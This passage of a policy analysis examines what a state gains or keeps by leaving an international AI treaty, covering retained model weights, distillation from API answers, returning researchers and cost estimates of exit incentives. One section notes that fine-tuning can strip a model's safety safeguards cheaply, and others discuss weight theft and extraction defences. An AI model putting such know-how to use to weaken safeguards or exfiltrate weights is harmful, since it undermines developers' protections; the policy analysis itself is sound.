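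American agreements also include obligations that may be more useful than recall. Safeguards on the exported material must continue permanently, and the conditions also cover any facility the recipient country builds using sensitive American technology. An AI treaty could similarly require a leaver to keep accepting inspection of any model it developed from shared weights. A government planning to race would probably refuse, but its refusal would give chip suppliers an early and fairly clear reason to stop selling to it.

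### Copying weights

A country that returns trained weights can keep a copy, which it can't do with a fuel rod. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a reactor's records, but watching an official delete a file of weights doesn't show them whether other copies exist.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If the leaver or anyone else published it, no member could recall it.

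A duty to surrender large clusters, like the one in MIRI's draft, would limit what a leaver could do with its copy of the weights but wouldn't make the copy useless. Gomes describes how developers compress models to run on consumer hardware.

Members also couldn't rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who can *fine-tune* a model, meaning train it a little further, can weaken its safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment that did this with ten examples for less than $0.20. It used OpenAI's own interface, so keeping the weights secret isn't enough if members can still fine-tune the model.

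Giving members access only through an API is safer, because a member that leaves keeps only the answers it saved. But API access is also less valuable to members, because their ministries would have to send data to another country and risk being cut off. A cautious government might therefore ask for the weights because nobody could take them away.

A compromise is to place the model in the member's own data centre, inside hardware that runs it without revealing the weights. Gomes lists this kind of protected hardware as a defence against extraction. The member's data would stay on site, and the hardware could stop working unless the treaty's operator regularly supplied a key. But a state that left would still have the machines and plenty of time to try to open them, perhaps with an intelligence agency's help.

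Weights on the operator's own machines still need protection from theft, including by visiting staff. A simple defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabit per second, the one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to copy out, which gives guards time to notice. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 *tokens*, or pieces of words, per second, enough to serve about 600 people at once at 50 tokens per second each. A service for whole countries would need far more capacity, and each increase would shorten the time needed to steal the file.

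### Learning from a model's answers

A member that never sees the weights can still copy some of what the model can do. In *distillation*, developers send a strong model many questions, save its answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. This can be much cheaper than discovering good answers independently, especially if the strong model also writes out its reasoning steps. Making a state return the weights wouldn't affect the distilled model, which has its own weights.

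In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so the traffic from any one account might not have looked unusual.

These figures come from a competitor that favours tighter controls on China, and they measure how much the developers collected, not how much their models improved. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens that Dennis and colleagues give for some of the largest known training datasets. So distillation on this scale could improve a trained model but couldn't replace the original training. A leaver would still need its own base model, or an open one, and enough chips to train it further.

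An AI treaty would make distillation easier in one way, because members would have legitimate accounts and wouldn't need thousands of false ones. A member could spend its whole notice period collecting answers. The operator could limit how many requests each country makes, hide the model's reasoning steps and look for suspicious patterns. It could also add hidden marks to the answers, which might later help prove copying but wouldn't undo it. Tighter limits would hinder honest users too, because a university testing a model for safety problems may also send it hundreds of thousands of systematic questions.

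### How quickly retained weights age

Copied weights lose much of their competitive value when better models appear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. If a state left with a copy of the newest model, anyone could download a model roughly as good about four months later.

The short lag seems to make retained weights a minor problem, but it also weakens the threat of cutting off access, since a leaver that took no weights could switch to open models. The leaver would always be about four months behind, which could matter a great deal for defending computer networks against attack but might hardly matter for translating documents or helping civil servants write code.

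The four-month lag is also an average based on test scores, and a model that does well on tests may be less useful in practice. More importantly, the lag was measured in a world with no treaty. If a treaty slowed frontier development to a third of its present speed, four months' worth of progress would take a year. Members would probably also restrict the publication of powerful models, so the leaver might have no open replacement to download. Under a complete halt, the copied weights would still match the best model years later, and the leaver could build something better from them. The stricter the treaty, therefore, the more reason there is to keep weights out of members' hands.

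Old weights also become cheaper to run. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that fall came from smaller models that could do the same work, which doesn't help a state with a fixed set of weights. But the index also found that hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a leaver could run about twice as many copies of the same weights for the same money after two years.

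### Methods and returning staff

Methods probably stay useful for longer than weights. A researcher who has helped to train a frontier model knows how to choose the data, what to do when a training run goes wrong, and which promising ideas failed. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 testing 20 ideas, at 5 each, and two work. A former employee who remembers those two can repeat them for 10, and may be able to apply them to several generations of models.

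Methods lose value over time, because a technique that works on one generation of chips may fail on a much larger cluster, and because competitors often discover it themselves. It takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good nuclear weapons designer, according to Michael Dennis. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI. But Dennis and colleagues report that leading companies pay some top researchers more than $1 million a year, which suggests that the companies can't easily replace them.

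Researchers who return to the United States or China, which have large clusters, can use their practical skills right away. In a country without a large cluster, returning researchers can still teach and advise, but their practical skills will gradually go out of date.

Members can't do much to stop people from going home. International human rights law protects the right to leave any country and to return to one's own. A joint laboratory can make its staff sign confidentiality agreements, but their own government is unlikely to enforce them after it has left the treaty. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted A. Q. Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he hadn't properly received the summons. He was running Pakistan's enrichment programme throughout, and a valid conviction would have done little to stop him.

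A laboratory has more control over what researchers learn while they are there. It could teach each one only part of the process, as the Soviet Union tried to do in China. But some Soviet advisers became so afraid of revealing secrets that they said only what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. A place in a laboratory run like that would be worth little, and few governments would stay in a treaty to keep it.

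A more practical rule would move a country's researchers to less sensitive work as soon as their government gave notice. After a twelve-month notice period, their knowledge of the newest methods would be a year out of date when they went home. The rule would be unfair to researchers who had no say in the decision, and they would still keep what they already knew. It would also fail if the government told its researchers about its plans before it told the other members.

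Members could also offer researchers jobs and residence permits, much as CERN's staff helped some Russian scientists find new employers. Many might accept. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. The departing government could respond by pressuring their relatives or offering generous salaries at home, so the people it wanted most might be the ones who returned.

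If the United States hosted the laboratory and then left the treaty, it would gain researchers. Its own would already be at home, and it could offer visas and high salaries to colleagues from the other member countries. The remaining members would try to persuade their own citizens to come back.

### What a leaver loses and keeps

The table assumes that the leaver doesn't host the shared cluster or own the companies that supply the models.

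| Benefit | Lost at once | Loses value over time | Stays with the leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing time | All future use | – | Results and files already downloaded |
| Model access through an API | New answers and newer models | Saved answers, as better models appear | Any model distilled from those answers |
| Trained weights | Updates and technical support | The copy's lead over open models, within months at the present pace but much more slowly under a halt | The file itself and any models developed from it |
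| Chips on the leaver's own soil | New deliveries | Their competitiveness, and eventually the chips themselves | The machines, unless it surrenders them or someone can disable them |
| Training methods | Future discoveries | Techniques tied to older chips and models | General methods and knowledge of what failed |
| Places in a joint laboratory | Use of the equipment and daily contact with colleagues | Practical skills, if the leaver has no cluster on which to use them | Researchers who return and those they train |
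| Safety research | Unpublished findings, if members withhold them | Tests designed for older models | Published papers and everything already shared |

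## How large the benefits must be to hold a leading AI state

According to the theory of commitment, a member stays in an AI treaty if its expected loss from being cut off, q × (B − R − K), is greater than its gain from leaving, G. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI treaty, but figures on chips and spending allow rough guesses. For the United States, guesses for B, the value of the benefits until it could replace them, range from $0.3 billion for a share of a research cluster to $300 billion for access to the only frontier model.

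### Who has the chips

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI. GPUs are the main type of AI chip. Epoch AI's later estimates of China's share are lower, though they measure different things.

| What Epoch AI measured | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cluster performance by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
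| AI computing power by destination since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The destination figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, include chips that China makes itself. The ownership figure for China, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out smuggled chips. This omission explains much of the gap between the destination and ownership figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million *H100-equivalents*, the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding them would raise China's share from 5 to about 9 per cent.

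Even the higher figures for China may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the United States has at least five times China's computing power on all of these measures.

### The price of a "CERN for AI"

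The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a shared laboratory for European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The think tank wants to make Europe more competitive and AI more trustworthy, not to hold states to a treaty, but the laboratory's budget is a rough guide to how much a group of middle powers might pool. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki expect the laboratory to need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips.

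American companies spend far more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. The total was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. At the July exchange rate in eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026), the laboratory would cost between $11.5 billion and $13.4 billion a year. Taking $730 billion for the companies gives

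730 ÷ 13.4 ≈ 54 and 730 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 63

The four companies plan to spend 54 to 63 times as much in a year as the laboratory would. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of its three-year budget in 17 to 20 days.

The comparison has flaws. For example, about a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went outside its cloud division, and the companies also build abroad. Spending may also fall. In a November survey reported in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Even if the total halved, it would be at least 27 times the laboratory's budget.

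The EU is already raising a similar sum. In July 2026 it invited bids to build AI "gigafactories", large shared data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that eighteen member states are taking part and puts American spending at 20 times the European total. The American figure covers one year and the European total will presumably cover several, so the yearly gap is wider.

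### Three sizes of benefit

The estimates need several assumptions, and most of them favour the threat:

- Using one H100-equivalent for a year is worth $12,000. That is roughly the laboratory's yearly budget divided by 1 million H100-equivalents, if each GB200 counts as five H100s.
- Yearly output is $30 trillion in the United States, $20 trillion in China and $2 trillion in the middle power, which has 1 per cent of the world's computing power.
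- Members have already paid for their benefits, so a leaver saves no fees.
- The others are certain to cut the leaver off, and it has no substitutes and keeps nothing. In the condition's terms, q is 1 and R and K are zero.

Suppose members share a research cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents and each of the three states gets a tenth of it. That adds 0.8 per cent to American capacity, 6 per cent to China's and 58 per cent to the middle power's. Each share is worth $1.2 billion a year, which the four American companies spend in about fourteen hours. Assume the United States could replace its share in three months, China in a year and the middle power in two years.

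The cluster would also quickly lose importance unless members kept adding to it. Its share of world capacity starts at about 6 per cent. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that share falls to about 2 per cent after one year and below 1 per cent after two.

Now suppose the pool has 60 per cent of world capacity, or about 10 million H100-equivalents. Members couldn't assemble this without American companies, since Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of world capacity. Assume that half the pool is outside the United States, as in Forethought's proposal, and that the United States uses 7 million H100-equivalents. If it left and seized the 5 million on its own soil, it would lose the use of 2 million, worth $24 billion a year. Six months seems a reasonable guess for how long it would take to replace the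 lost capacity if its suppliers kept selling to it. Broadcom shipped that much computing power in TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

China would find this much harder. Suppose it used 1 million of the pool's H100-equivalents, worth $12 billion a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold that year and Nvidia supplies 60 per cent of the increase, Huawei would make at most about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing the 1 million would take half of Huawei's output for three years at that rate. Assume the middle power used 300,000, worth $3.6 billion a year, and would need five years to replace them.

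In the third case, members have banned frontier training outside a joint project, so a country that leaves loses access to the world's best model. We assume this model raises a country's output by 1 per cent compared with the best model available outside. The United States could probably train a replacement within a year, because it has the companies and most of the chips. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so a government could redirect some of the rest. We assume China would need two years and the middle power five, though the middle power might never manage it.

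| Benefit | State | Value a year | Time to replace | Total loss | Loss as a share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | United States | $1.2bn | 3 months | $0.3bn | 0.001% |
| | China | $1.2bn | 1 year | $1.2bn | 0.006% |
| | Middle power | $1.2bn | 2 years | $2.4bn | 0.12% |
| Pool with most chips | United States | $24bn | 6 months | $12bn | 0.04% |
| | China | $12bn | 3 years | $36bn | 0.18% |
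| | Middle power | $3.6bn | 5 years | $18bn | 0.9% |
| Only frontier model | United States | $300bn | 1 year | $300bn | 1% |
| | China | $200bn | 2 years | $400bn | 2% |
| | Middle power | $20bn | 5 years | $100bn | 5% |

Each state would leave if its exit gain were larger than its total loss. The next table varies the assumptions for the United States, and the same multipliers apply to the other two states.

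| Change | Research cluster | Pool with most chips | Only frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.3bn | $12bn | $300bn |
| Only an even chance of a cut-off | $0.15bn | $6bn | $150bn |
| The leaver keeps or substitutes half | $0.15bn | $6bn | $150bn |
| The benefit is worth five times as much | $1.5bn | $60bn | $1,500bn |
| Replacement takes four times as long | $1.2bn | $48bn | $1,200bn |
| Both of the last two | $6bn | $240bn | $6,000bn |

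The loss from leaving also depends on where the pool is located. The United States would lose nothing if the whole pool were on its own soil, and $42 billion rather than $12 billion if it were all abroad. But only about 4.8 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States today, so even an equal split would require nearly all of them, plus some that American companies agreed to send abroad.

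The frontier model figure is the least certain and could easily be too high. If leavers could download open models only a few months behind the best, the difference in output might be far below 1 per cent. The project might also give its models away. The Centre for Future Generations would publish its laboratory's early models openly, license the weights of riskier ones to qualified firms, and keep only the most dangerous on its own servers. A leaver would still have access to the open models and could keep copies of the licensed weights.

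### How large the exit gain could be

A government may hope that leaving will give it a *decisive lead*, an AI advantage so large that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. Forethought suggests that American leaders could come to take seriously the prospect of growth that doubles the economy every year. If the United States began growing that fast a year before anyone else, its annual output would be about $30 trillion higher by the time the others began. We assume that a decisive lead is worth $30 trillion to the United States, though a government might value the military power more.

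If the United States values a decisive lead at a year of its output, a 1 per cent chance of one is worth $300 billion, as much as it would lose by giving up access to the only frontier model. The last column of the first table gives the chance at which each of the other states would break even by leaving, if they also value a lead at a year of their own output. If the United States would lose only its access to a shared research cluster, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a decisive lead would be enough for it to leave.

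A state gains less by leaving the treaty if its exit makes others race or if its government fears the technology. Suppose that a rival winning the race and a serious accident would each also cost the United States $30 trillion.

| What the American government believes about leaving | Exit gain |
|---|---|
| It brings a 20% chance of a decisive lead and no new dangers | $6 trillion |
| It also brings a 15% chance that a rival wins | $1.5 trillion |
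| It also brings a 4% chance of a serious accident | $0.3 trillion |
| The chance of an accident is 5%, not 4% | 0 |

In this example, a one-percentage-point increase in the perceived risk of an accident does as much to keep the United States in the treaty as the threat of losing the frontier model. The fear of a race matters even more, but only if staying would prevent one. If Washington believed that China was secretly training a frontier model, the United States would face the 15 per cent risk whether it stayed or left, so the risk wouldn't reduce its exit gain. Inspections that convinced Washington that China wasn't doing this would therefore lower the exit gain by $4.5 trillion, fifteen times the value of the frontier model in the first table.

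Leaders may also expect much less from AI. Forethought thinks it more likely that the American political elite will see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet. A year's head start might then be worth 1 or 2 per cent of output, or $300–600 billion, and the prospect of losing access to the only frontier model could be enough to keep the United States in the treaty. But Forethought expects governments to be more likely to create a joint project if they believe that AI could transform the economy within a year or so. That belief would make a decisive lead look more valuable, but it would probably also make governments more afraid of the technology, and the outcome may depend on which effect is stronger.

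### Can benefits hold a state that isn't dependent on them?

One view is that benefits can hold only states that depend on them. The estimates for the middle power fit this view. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's computing power by 2031, so a single middle power has almost no chance of a decisive lead. Even if it put its chances at 0.1 per cent, it would expect to gain $2 billion by leaving, less than the $2.4 billion it would lose by giving up access to the research cluster. It would also have few other places to rent chips. Gomes cites a count of 49 public cloud regions with GPUs in the United States and China together and 52 in the rest of the world. But if the United States left too and offered chips to friendly states, the middle power could replace its losses almost at once.

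China is a harder case for this view because it can build frontier models but would struggle to win a race. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. If Chinese leaders thought their chance of a decisive lead was below 2 per cent, losing access to the only frontier model would outweigh that chance. They would also have to trust the other members, especially the United States, to keep sharing the model, and they have little reason to.

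The opposing view is that benefits can keep even the leader in a treaty if they include things it can't replace, such as chips, talent and supply chains. Forethought's case for American membership relies partly on these. For instance, a joint project could give the United States first access to new chips, and supplier countries might stop selling to it if it stayed out.

The possible loss of chip supplies is much larger than any research budget. Google says that about 65 per cent of its investment in technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment. If the other three companies spend the same share, and a third of Amazon's spending is outside its cloud business, the four plan to buy about $425 billion of this equipment in 2026. That is roughly 35 times the yearly budget of the "CERN for AI", and much of the equipment depends on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

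If suppliers refused to sell, the companies would keep their $425 billion, so the loss is only the equipment's value above its price. If the equipment were worth 20 per cent more than its price, the loss would be $85 billion a year, or $340 billion if replacing the suppliers took four years. That would outweigh a chance of up to about 1 per cent of gaining a decisive lead. If the equipment were worth twice its price, the four-year loss would be $1.7 trillion, which would outweigh a chance of up to about 6 per cent.

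Four years may be too short. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a Taiwanese industry of more than 300 companies that ranges from chip design to packaging and testing. One TSMC factory in Arizona is already running, but according to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, the site is still far from being able to substitute for production in Taiwan.

So the second view is right about the size of this threat, but an embargo works slowly. Suppose the United States kept its 72 per cent of existing capacity and every new chip went elsewhere. If world capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the US share would fall to 28 per cent after one year and 11 per cent after two. The United States would still have the most computing power in the world for several months.

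The suppliers would also lose some of their best customers if they carried out the threat. If Washington thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that they would, its expected loss would fall from $1.7 trillion to $170 billion.

American export controls already deny China much of the supply of advanced AI chips that a treaty could threaten to withhold. An embargo covering other chips too might still hurt China more than America, since Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan would disrupt China's own chip production less than Taiwan's. These claims could both be true, because China's factories use many imported chips that have nothing to do with AI.

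The threat of losing talent would do less to keep the United States in the treaty. Reddel and Pataki cite a study which found that 55 per cent of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain. Other members could forbid their citizens to work on American projects, as Forethought suggests, but many of those people already live in the United States and could decide to stay.

Sharing costs might matter more as training gets more expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the United States held 52 per cent of the equity and the countries that receive the outsiders' 10 per cent paid nothing, it would pay about $580 billion of this and its partners would pay the other $420 billion. That saving is more than the frontier model was worth in the first table. It would help American companies, since five of the largest spent $14 billion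 more on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 than their businesses generated in cash, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). But the saving would deter an exit only until the partners had paid for the run. After that, the United States could leave without losing the money, provided it could take the model with it.

### What leaders think a lead is worth

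All these exit gains depend on leaders' private valuations. Companies' spending indicates what they expect to earn from chips, but a decisive lead has no market price. A president may also care more about the next election than about a loss spread over four years, or may refuse on principle to be subject to a foreign veto.

Past behaviour gives only rough limits on how large the benefits must be. Turkey bought Russian missiles despite a US threat to remove it from the F-35 programme, which suggests that it valued the missiles more, but not by how much. For AI, there are no comparable threats to learn from, successful or failed.

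Better estimates of what a shared cluster is worth would do little to show how large the benefits must be to keep the United States in the treaty. If one president put the chance of a decisive lead at 1 per cent and another put it at 20, their estimates of the gain from leaving would differ by $5.7 trillion, even if they agreed on every other figure. That difference is 19 times the estimated value of the only frontier model and 19,000 times that of a share in the research cluster.
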